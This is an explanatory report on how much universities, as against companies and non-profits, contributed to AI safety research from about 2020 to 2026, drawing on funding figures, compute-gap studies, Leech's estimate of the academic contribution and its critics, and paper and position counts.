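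Nicholas Carlini, who had moved from Berkeley to Google Brain, wrote "On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness" (2019) with researchers including Aleksander Madry and Dimitris Tsipras of MIT. The paper gives practical advice for testing defenses. For example, an attacker who may change an image without limit should always succeed, since they could replace the whole picture. If a simulated attack fails even then, the test is faulty and the defense may offer no protection.

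The share of papers at leading AI conferences that had both university and company authors stayed flat from 2010 to 2017 and then rose until 2020 or 2021, according to *Investigating Industry--Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). CHAI's researchers took part in DeepMind's 2019 workshop on AGI safety and helped the Partnership on AI develop norms for publishing AI research responsibly.

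### A theorem from MIRI

MIRI spent about $7.5 million in 2020, while CHAI spent about $1.65 million. Russell sat on MIRI's advisory board, and some of his center's research started from MIRI's ideas. The off-switch game, for instance, addressed the problem of how to build a machine that accepts correction and shutdown, which Nate Soares and colleagues at MIRI had called "corrigibility".

Andrew Critch's theorem on cooperation between programs came more directly from MIRI. It applies to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose two programs can read each other's code. Each searches for a proof that the other will cooperate, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects.

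It looks as if neither program could ever get started. The first has to prove that the second will find a proof that the first will find a proof, and so on. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, provides a way out. If a formal system can prove the statement "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. Let P be "both programs cooperate". The argument then goes as follows:

1. Suppose there is a proof of P.
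2. Each program finds the proof and learns that the other will cooperate.
3. Each program therefore cooperates, which makes P true.
4. So if P is provable, P is true. By Löb's theorem, there really is a proof of P, and the programs will find it.

A program that always defects can't exploit this rule, because no sound proof will show that it cooperates.

Step 2 is the weak point because Löb's theorem allows proofs of any length, but a real program has to stop searching at some point and could miss a very long one. Critch proved a version of the theorem for limited searches, which shows that the two programs will still cooperate if the limit is high enough.

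MIRI's researchers had conjectured this result but found it hard to state rigorously enough for peer review. Critch developed the formal version at MIRI and took it through review at CHAI, and the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* published it in 2019. Russell thought engineers might apply it by building on software that comes with a checkable proof of its own properties.

Russell hoped for more joint work with MIRI on machines that are part of the world they reason about. This was difficult partly because MIRI had decided to keep most of its new research private, and PhD students need publications to get jobs. In December 2020, MIRI announced that its main line of research since 2017 had not made enough progress and that some of its staff would leave.

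Critch also founded BERI, which helped CHAI with staff and equipment but left the choice of research to the professors. Computing was one of the most serious practical problems for university groups.

### How large was the computing gap?

*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) examined 650 notable AI models and counted as large-scale those in the top quarter of models of their time by the amount of computing used. University labs' share of large-scale models fell from around 65 percent in the early 2010s to about 10 percent by the early 2020s. Companies working alone produced around 81 percent of these models in 2022.

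Universities fell behind because the cost of keeping up rose so quickly. The computing used to train models doubled every six months on average, a 256-fold increase in four years. If a fixed sum buys twice as much computing every two years, it buys only four times as much after four, so a university group would have had to multiply its computing budget by 64 between 2016 and 2020 to keep pace.

As well as money, large training runs need engineers who can make many processors work together and fix them when they fail, whereas one person or a small team often does the research for a PhD. Some companies also owned the data centers that everyone else had to rent from.

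The gap in everyday research was smaller. Besiroglu and colleagues recorded the hardware described in 2,333 papers from the 2021 NeurIPS conference. On average, teams with a company author reported hardware five times as powerful as that of other teams. About 30 percent of the company teams had more powerful hardware than the best-equipped university team, but some had no more than a typical university group. These figures cover the hardware's theoretical speed but not how long teams used it, so the difference in total computing could be larger.

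Much university research on safety around 2020 needed little computing. Proving a theorem about assistance games took none, and Gleave's adversarial robots needed far less training than the opponents they were trained to beat. But Dan Hendrycks depended on OpenAI to study GPT-3. He could test it on moral questions because the company let selected outsiders send it text, though he couldn't retrain the model or look inside it. The roughly $1.1 million computer cluster that BERI later set up for CHAI would not have ended this dependence, since training the largest models cost tens of millions.

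Researchers could avoid part of the problem by studying models that companies had released. Google released the language model BERT in 2018, and the number of NeurIPS papers that studied it or its close relatives more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, to 65. Studying a released model costs much less than building one, but the company decides what outsiders can examine. Besiroglu and colleagues worried that influential models would get less independent scrutiny as a result. They recommended public computing centers that would prioritize research on safety, security and how models work.

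### University, company or non-profit?

*The De-democratization of AI* (2020) describes how speakers at AAAI 2020, a leading AI conference, debated whether academics should concentrate on problems that companies had no immediate interest in. The proposal makes sense as a division of labor, because a company with more computers and engineers will usually solve a commercial problem first. But it has a serious drawback for safety, because if academics stay away from the systems that companies care about most, few independent people will be able to check the companies' claims about them.

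An online essay from about 2022, *The role of academia in AI Safety*, argued that more safety researchers should work in universities. It argued that peer review forces people to turn vague worries into specific problems and show that their solutions work, that students get experienced mentors, and that the public is more likely to take a subject seriously if it is an established academic field. These reasons would also have applied in 2020.

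Russell also made a political argument, quoting Paul Berg, a Nobel laureate who had helped organize a 1975 meeting on the risks of genetic engineering. Berg had concluded that scientists at publicly funded institutions should work with the public on regulation as early as possible, because it would be too late once company scientists dominated the field.

In reply to the essay, one critic pointed out that much of the progress in working out what the parts of a neural network do had come from Chris Olah and his colleagues at OpenAI and Anthropic, even though the problem was clear enough for academics to work on. A defender of universities answered that LIME and SHAP, two of the most widely used methods for explaining a model's predictions, came from academia. Both could be right, because LIME and SHAP address a different problem. They estimate which parts of an input influenced an answer and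 don't require looking inside the network.

Supporters of non-profits and independent research were more worried about incentives. A student who has to publish will tend to pick a problem that can be illustrated with current systems and finished in a year or two, but the most important problem may not meet either condition. One critic thought academia might solve alignment in 100 years when people needed a solution in 10. In the comments on *We Should Prepare for a Larger Representation of Academia in AI Safety* (2023), another reader doubted that a student could publish enough on controlling a fully autonomous machine to fill a dissertation.

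Research on AI safety could lead to an academic job. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a PhD student at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), published papers on the subject at selective conferences, and MIT hired him. However, his supervisor was Stuart Russell, whose reputation and funding few other professors could match. A student elsewhere with the same research idea might well have had to work on something else.

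The critics also doubted that money for universities would always reach safety research. One suspected that if a donor endowed a professorship in AGI safety, the university would fund what its professors were already doing and add the phrase "AGI safety" to its press releases. This critic thought a grant for a specific professor's project was easier to judge. Open Philanthropy mostly gave grants of this kind.

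The essay's writer and this critic eventually agreed that the right place depends on the person and the project, which was sensible advice in 2020. Someone who needed to train a very large language model or study its internals had to be at a company, while someone proving theorems could work almost anywhere. A student who was unsure had a good reason to start with a PhD, because companies and non-profits hired people with doctorates, but universities rarely made anyone a professor without one. The main drawback of a PhD was the time it took, which mattered most to people who expected very capable AI soon.

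### Where the main people are in 2026

The computing gap between universities and companies has grown since 2020. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that companies produced 90 percent of notable AI models in 2024. But companies have become less involved in academic publishing. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) found that the share of papers with a company author at five AI conferences peaked between 2018 and 2021 and then fell. Freedom to publish is therefore probably a bigger advantage of university jobs than it was in 2020. University researchers still write most papers. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) found that 65 percent of the 2025 preprints it could classify had only university authors and 9 percent had only company authors, but it left more than a third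 of the preprints unclassified.

Several professors have gone to companies to lead safety work. Dragan began leading AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind around the start of 2024 and kept her Berkeley professorship. Shah, a former student at the center where Dragan taught, has led AGI safety research at DeepMind.

Madry ran MIT's Center for Deployable Machine Learning before he joined OpenAI in 2023. He led its Preparedness team, which assesses whether new models could cause catastrophes, for example through cyberattacks or biological weapons. In mid-2024 OpenAI moved him to work on AI reasoning, and in May 2026 he left, as Infobae's *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (2026) reports.

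On October 19, 2026, Madry announced that he was returning to OpenAI. He said he had left to work on making AI more useful, but that there was now "a different regime of AI progress" and safety had to become a central priority. La Nación's *Prioridad central* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had asked him to return and help with questions about the pace of progress.

Madry's career shows that a safety researcher who joins a company can lose control over what they work on. OpenAI moved him to another subject within about a year, which a university can't easily do to a tenured professor. He has lost little job security, because he is still on leave from MIT and could presumably return. The move has hurt MIT more, because students who might have worked with him there have had to find other supervisors for three years.

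Hadfield-Menell and Fisac are still professors, and both train students in safety research. Universities have therefore kept some of the researchers who started around 2020, and have also supplied some of the people who run company safety teams.

Others have set up non-profits. Gleave co-founded FAR.AI in 2022, and Steinhardt co-founded Transluce in 2024 while he was a professor at Berkeley. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Transluce as one of four outside organizations that will work on OpenAI's premises to evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. The others are Apollo Research, Goodfire and METR, which was founded by Beth Barnes, a speaker in the Stanford effective altruism series. None of the four is a university group. A non-profit or company can assign full-time staff to such work and delay publishing the results, which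 is harder for a professor whose students need papers to graduate.

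## How large was the academic contribution?

Published counts of AI safety papers from 2019 range from 9 to 92. The people who made them disagreed about what to include, and each lacked some of the data. None of the counts gives a total for US universities, but they show which assumptions make the academic contribution look large or small.

### Who counts as an academic?

When Gavin Leech, then a PhD student, published *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* in July 2020, people in effective altruism often argued that AI safety deserved support partly because so few people worked on it. In 2017, 80,000 Hours had estimated that fewer than 100 people worldwide were working on how to make AI safe. Seb Farquhar put total spending at $9.09 million in 2018, but he left out anyone who worked on verification or transparency for reasons other than AI safety. Leech thought such omissions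 made the field look much smaller than it was.

He compared two groups. The first, which he called "EA safety", was people working directly on controlling very advanced AI at places such as MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The second was academics whose research might help with the same problem, even if they had never thought about it.

Leech guessed that about a third of EA safety work took place at universities, and he kept that third in the first group to avoid counting it twice. CHAI is therefore not part of the "academic contribution" in his title, which refers to people more like Zico Kolter or the Stanford verification researchers.

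### Leech's formula

The calculation starts with academic computer scientists working on AI, of whom Leech estimated there were 84,000 to 103,000. It multiplies that number by SR, the share of their work that bears on long-term safety:

SR = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

- C is the share of AI research that makes systems more capable.
- S is the share that makes existing systems safer ("short-term safety").
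- CS is the share of capabilities research that also helps with short-term safety, such as making a classifier less sensitive to noise.
- SL is the share of short-term safety research that also helps with long-term safety.

Leech put his own guesses in an online model and invited readers to change them. The values here are only illustrative. Suppose there are 90,000 academics, C is 80 percent, S is 2 percent, CS is 5 percent and SL is 10 percent. Then

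SR = (0.8 × 0.05 × 0.1) + (0.02 × 0.1) = 0.004 + 0.002 = 0.006

and 90,000 × 0.006 = 540. The academics would be doing as much relevant work as 540 people working on nothing else.

Leech then assumed that a unit of this work was 80 percent less effective than a unit of work aimed directly at AGI, which reduces the 540 to 108. For comparison, he counted about 110 researchers in the 2019 edition of an annual review by Larks, a pseudonymous writer who assesses the field for donors. He also knew of 37 people who posted on the Alignment Forum and worked on the subject full-time. With these made-up percentages, the two groups are about equal.

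The result changes a good deal if one value changes and the others stay the same:

| Value changed | Low case | Result | High case | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of academics (90,000) | 84,000 | 101 | 103,000 | 124 |
| S, short-term safety (2%) | 1% | 90 | 5% | 162 |
| CS, capabilities work that helps short-term safety (5%) | 1% | 50 | 20% | 324 |
| SL, short-term work that helps long-term safety (10%) | 1% | 11 | 50% | 540 |
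| Discount (80%) | 98% | 11 | 10% | 486 |

SL and the discount affect the estimate most because they multiply everything else, and nobody can look either of them up. The number of academics is the easiest value to measure, but it has the least effect. Leech acknowledged that if short-term and long-term safety are separate kinds of problem, the relevance of academic work is close to zero, however many academics there are.

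He tried to make the other assumptions unfavorable to his conclusion. He left out companies and every academic field except technical AI. He also ignored some advantages of universities, including experienced supervisors, influence on policy and access to government money. He was confident that academics had made a notable contribution but had little confidence in any particular number.

### Was it 30 percent or half?

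Buck Shlegeris, then at MIRI, wrote the most detailed reply. He gave Leech about a 30 percent chance of being roughly right about the relative size of the two contributions. He thought it more likely that EA safety did "something like 70%" of the work once each piece was weighted by its value, which would require a discount well above 80 percent. He argued that alignment probably needed people's full attention, so researchers trying to do something else would rarely solve its central problems.

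With the illustrative numbers, a 70 to 30 split requires a discount of about 91 percent. The 110 EA researchers would then do 70 percent of the work, and the academics would do the work of another 47 EA researchers.

This disagreement is smaller than it seems. Leech had claimed only that the academic contribution was at least of the same order as the EA one, and 30 percent is of the same order as 70. Shlegeris's 30 percent also leaves out EA work done at universities. If Leech was right that a third of EA safety work took place there, and that third was as valuable as the rest, it adds about 23 percentage points, bringing the universities' share to about 53 percent. The true figure on these assumptions would be lower, because some of the non-EA work came from companies.

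Shlegeris also criticized Leech's examples of relevant academic ideas, which spanned about two decades and included inverse reinforcement learning and adversarial training. Shlegeris considered two pieces of EA work from 2019 alone more significant than any of them: a proposal that advanced AI might take the form of many separate services instead of a single agent, and an analysis of how a trained system might develop goals of its own. Leech replied that he had listed only the academic work he happened to know, and that if even he could think of nine examples, there were probably many more. He agreed that weighting work by value was better than counting researchers, and asked whether anyone had reviewed the field that way.

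Vojta Kovařík, whom Leech had thanked for comments on the post, was unsure how much it mattered whether researchers knew about existential risk. He thought that not knowing might make their work only 10 percent less useful, but he wouldn't have been too surprised by 98 percent. The last row of the table uses these two figures. He concluded that if motivation matters that much, persuading academics to work on the problem for the right reasons would be extremely valuable.

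Another reader argued that formal methods were useless for safety because nobody could write a formal definition of "aligned" for a program to check. When someone asked why Stanford and Carnegie Mellon were working on them, the reader weakened the claim, saying that formal methods were not useful yet. The exchange shows a problem with using a single value for SL, because the overlap with long-term safety varied widely even within the Stanford center.

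### Does everyone's field look bigger this way?

Ben Todd of 80,000 Hours accepted Leech's main point but noted that it applies to most problems. Another reader gave the example of animal welfare, which nobody would call well staffed just because many academics study animals. If every cause receives about the same amount of accidental help, counting that help will not change which causes are most neglected.

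Leech answered that the total mattered as well as the ranking. He said people planning safety research needed to know, "is a giant wave of thousands of smart people going to come?" He did not think his estimate made AI safety a much lower priority, because even the larger field was tiny compared with the effort to make AI more capable.

A headcount can also hide gaps, which matter more when one kind of work can't substitute for another. One reader suggested that safety probably requires both robustness and alignment, in which case a thousand people working on robustness could not make up for having nobody work on alignment. Leech agreed that direct work was still necessary.

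The most practical criticism came later from Dan, a reader who was putting AI models into hospital radiology clinics. He thought Leech had missed a large amount of safety work by looking only at academia. Dan's team had to build additional models to detect unusual images and check that a scan showed the right part of the body, and he thought every large company using machine learning had similar problems and a strong commercial reason to solve them. Leech agreed that industry was more important, although companies published only about a tenth as much AI research as universities.

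After reading the replies, Leech concluded that "the numbers are wrong and the argument is sound". That seems about right for the weaker claim that some academic work helped. The stronger claim, that academics contributed as much as everyone else, depends almost entirely on SL and the discount.

### Counting papers by motive

In *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* (TAI stands for transformative AI), Riedel and Deibel (2020) counted papers instead of people. They wanted to help donors judge organizations by their research and give other researchers a bibliography to build on.

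Riedel and Deibel included a paper only if it was directly motivated by the challenge of making transformative AI turn out well and contributed something substantial to it. The paper didn't have to mention transformative AI, because some researchers worked in departments where that would have seemed strange. They left out papers that would probably have been written anyway. They generally excluded work on the safety of self-driving cars and included work on the foundations of decision theory for AGI. These criteria exclude much of the Stanford Center for AI Safety's work.

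One bibliography was meant to be complete only for papers from 2016 to 2020 associated with 17 organizations that worked at least partly on the safety of transformative AI. It included about 360 of these papers. Only two of the 17 organizations, CHAI and Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, were groups at US universities. The rest included companies, non-profits and several institutes at Oxford and Cambridge.

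In this comparison, CHAI was one of the four largest producers of technical papers, along with DeepMind, OpenAI and the Future of Humanity Institute. It ranked second in citations to technical work, ahead of MIRI. Riedel and Deibel divided the credit for joint papers equally among the organizations involved, however much each had contributed. They warned that citations measure how much people discuss a paper, which is a poor guide to its importance.

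### Steinhardt's objection

Jacob Steinhardt pointed out in a comment that the database favored work with a well-known safety organization's name on it. It included AugMix, a method for making classifiers more robust by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, some of them at DeepMind. It left out a test of robustness to blurred, noisy and otherwise damaged images that Hendrycks published the same year without DeepMind. The test had four times as many citations as AugMix and would easily have topped the list for 2019.

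The database also included Steinhardt's work on certificates with Aditi Raghunathan and Percy Liang, but not the certificates from Kolter's group or its paper on randomized smoothing. Steinhardt saw no reason to treat them differently. He thought the bias hurt junior PhD students most, and he admitted he was biased himself because he had worked with some of them.

Riedel added the missing papers but expected to remove them at the next review, along with similar ones from DeepMind, because he thought people would have written them even if nobody had worried about transformative AI. Steinhardt replied that this was too strict. He said someone else would probably have produced similar papers within three years, but that the same was true of most of the CHAI and DeepMind papers already in the database.

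He then imagined that a few people at MIRI had worked on verifying neural networks and the rest of the field had ignored them. Their papers would probably have met the rule. In reality, Kolter's and Raghunathan's early papers had shown two promising approaches, many researchers had followed, and verification now looked like an ordinary academic subject. Riedel said he would leave out the imaginary MIRI papers too, which is consistent but doesn't remove the difficulty.

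A rule that excludes papers people would have written anyway tends to undercount work on approaches that succeed. If Stuart Russell's approach had become a normal part of AI research by 2020, as he hoped, academics everywhere would have been writing papers on it for ordinary reasons, and fewer of those papers would have qualified. The rule is therefore a poor measure of how much universities contributed, though it suits a donor who wants to know what an extra dollar will buy.

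Riedel and Deibel had practical reasons for their choices. The database was a side project, and neither had the technical background to judge whether a paper on robustness was important. Asking organizations for lists of their papers was much quicker than searching the whole literature.

### Output and budgets in Larks's review

Larks's 2020 review also compared each organization's research over about a year with its budget. It described ten items from CHAI, which Larks presented as a sample of a much larger output. They included ARCHES, Adam Gleave's method for comparing rewards, and the new edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook. For MIRI, the review described three forum posts.

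Dividing each organization's 2020 spending by these numbers gives $165,000 per item for CHAI and $2.5 million for MIRI. The comparison is nearly worthless, because a standard textbook counts the same as a blog post and MIRI's figure is high mostly because it decided not to publish. CHAI's budget probably also leaves out some of the cost of its papers, since universities pay professors' salaries and many students have other grants.

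Still, the review is useful for judging individual papers, because Larks explained what was new in each and often what was wrong with it. This is closer than any of the counts to the weighting by value that Shlegeris and Leech both wanted, but Larks did not combine these judgments into a total.

### Five totals for the same two years

AI Watch, an online database of people and organizations, records jobs instead. A newer count covers papers at selective machine learning conferences and uses a language model to classify them as safety-related or not. The table compares these with the earlier figures.

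| Source and what it counts | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Larks's review, as Leech counted it: paper-sized pieces of EA safety work | About 50 | – |
| Riedel and Deibel: technical papers from the 17 organizations | 73 | 50 |
| Riedel and Deibel: technical papers from anywhere | 92 | 82 |
| Conference count: accepted papers about safety | 9 | 26 |
| AI Watch: positions that started that year | 872 | 876 |

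The sources conflict on whether the field grew. Technical papers from the 17 organizations fell by almost a third, while safety papers at the conferences nearly tripled. Papers from outside the 17 organizations rose from 19 to 32 (the third row minus the second), although Riedel and Deibel had not searched for these thoroughly.

### Definitions and missing data

Better records would settle some of these differences. Riedel and Deibel published their database on December 22, 2020, before many organizations had updated their lists for the year, and they found some papers through reviews published even earlier. These early dates probably explain part of the drop in 2020, but not why papers on strategy and governance showed no similar drop. Riedel and Deibel also considered the pandemic and a shift towards blog posts as explanations, but reached no firm conclusion.

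AI Watch lists about 9,060 positions but gives no end date for 6,172 of them. Some of those people are presumably still in the job, while others left without anyone recording it, so the database can't show how many people were active at the end of 2020. Counting positions also counts some people more than once, such as Paul Christiano, who appears under ten organizations.

Outsiders can easily misjudge what even a small organization works on. Leech wrote that about half of MIRI's research since 2016 was on its machine learning agenda. Rob Bensinger of MIRI corrected him, saying its researchers looked at those problems occasionally but mostly hadn't found them tractable enough to focus on.

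More data would not settle the other differences, which depend on whether randomized smoothing counts as AI safety, whether CHAI belongs with academia or with effective altruism, and whether a paper's motive matters. These choices have large effects. According to Steinhardt, including all the relevant work by Hendrycks and Raghunathan would have put them at or near the top of the citation lists in most years.

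One solution is to measure each research area separately. *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, from Georgetown's CSET, calls AI safety a "fuzzy catch-all" and looks separately for groups of related papers on robustness, interpretability and reward learning. A reader who thinks that only reward learning helps with advanced AI can ignore the other two. This makes disagreement about what to include visible, but readers still have to decide for themselves.

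### What newer counts add

Counting papers has become much easier since 2020 because a language model can now read them. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a database made this way. A reader objected that its category for adversarial robustness was too broad and should distinguish between different attacks on chatbots. In 2020 the term mostly referred to altered images, so a single category could hide a large change in what researchers were studying.

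The conference count, which extends to 2026, shows very fast growth:

| Year | Papers about safety | Share of all accepted papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 1 in 300 |
| 2020 | 26 | 1 in 141 |
| 2022 | 48 | 1 in 104 |
| 2023 | 101 | 1 in 66 |
| 2024 | 370 | 1 in 24 |

By 2026 the yearly number of safety papers was more than 100 times the 2019 figure, and their share was more than 25 times as large. About three quarters of the 2,328 safety papers in the count come from 2025 and 2026. However, the growth rate depends heavily on the 2019 figure, which is only nine papers. A language model may easily miss early work that didn't use today's vocabulary, and if it missed just nine papers from that year, the true growth would be half as large. The rise from 2023 to 2024 is better evidence of growth because it starts from 101 papers.

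Another count covered only generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content). Five large AI companies and six US universities, including Stanford, Berkeley, MIT and Carnegie Mellon, wrote 9,439 papers on it between January 2020 and March 2025. The researchers classed 1,178 of these, about one in eight, as work on safety and reliability. Because the count covers only generative AI, it leaves out most of what the university groups were doing in 2020, such as assistance games, collision avoidance and robust image classifiers. A low starting point in such data therefore does not show that universities had done little.

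This growth does not show that universities now do a larger share of AI safety work. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, AI companies are increasingly doing it themselves. Paper counts will tend to understate that change because they leave out safety work that companies do on their own models and never publish.
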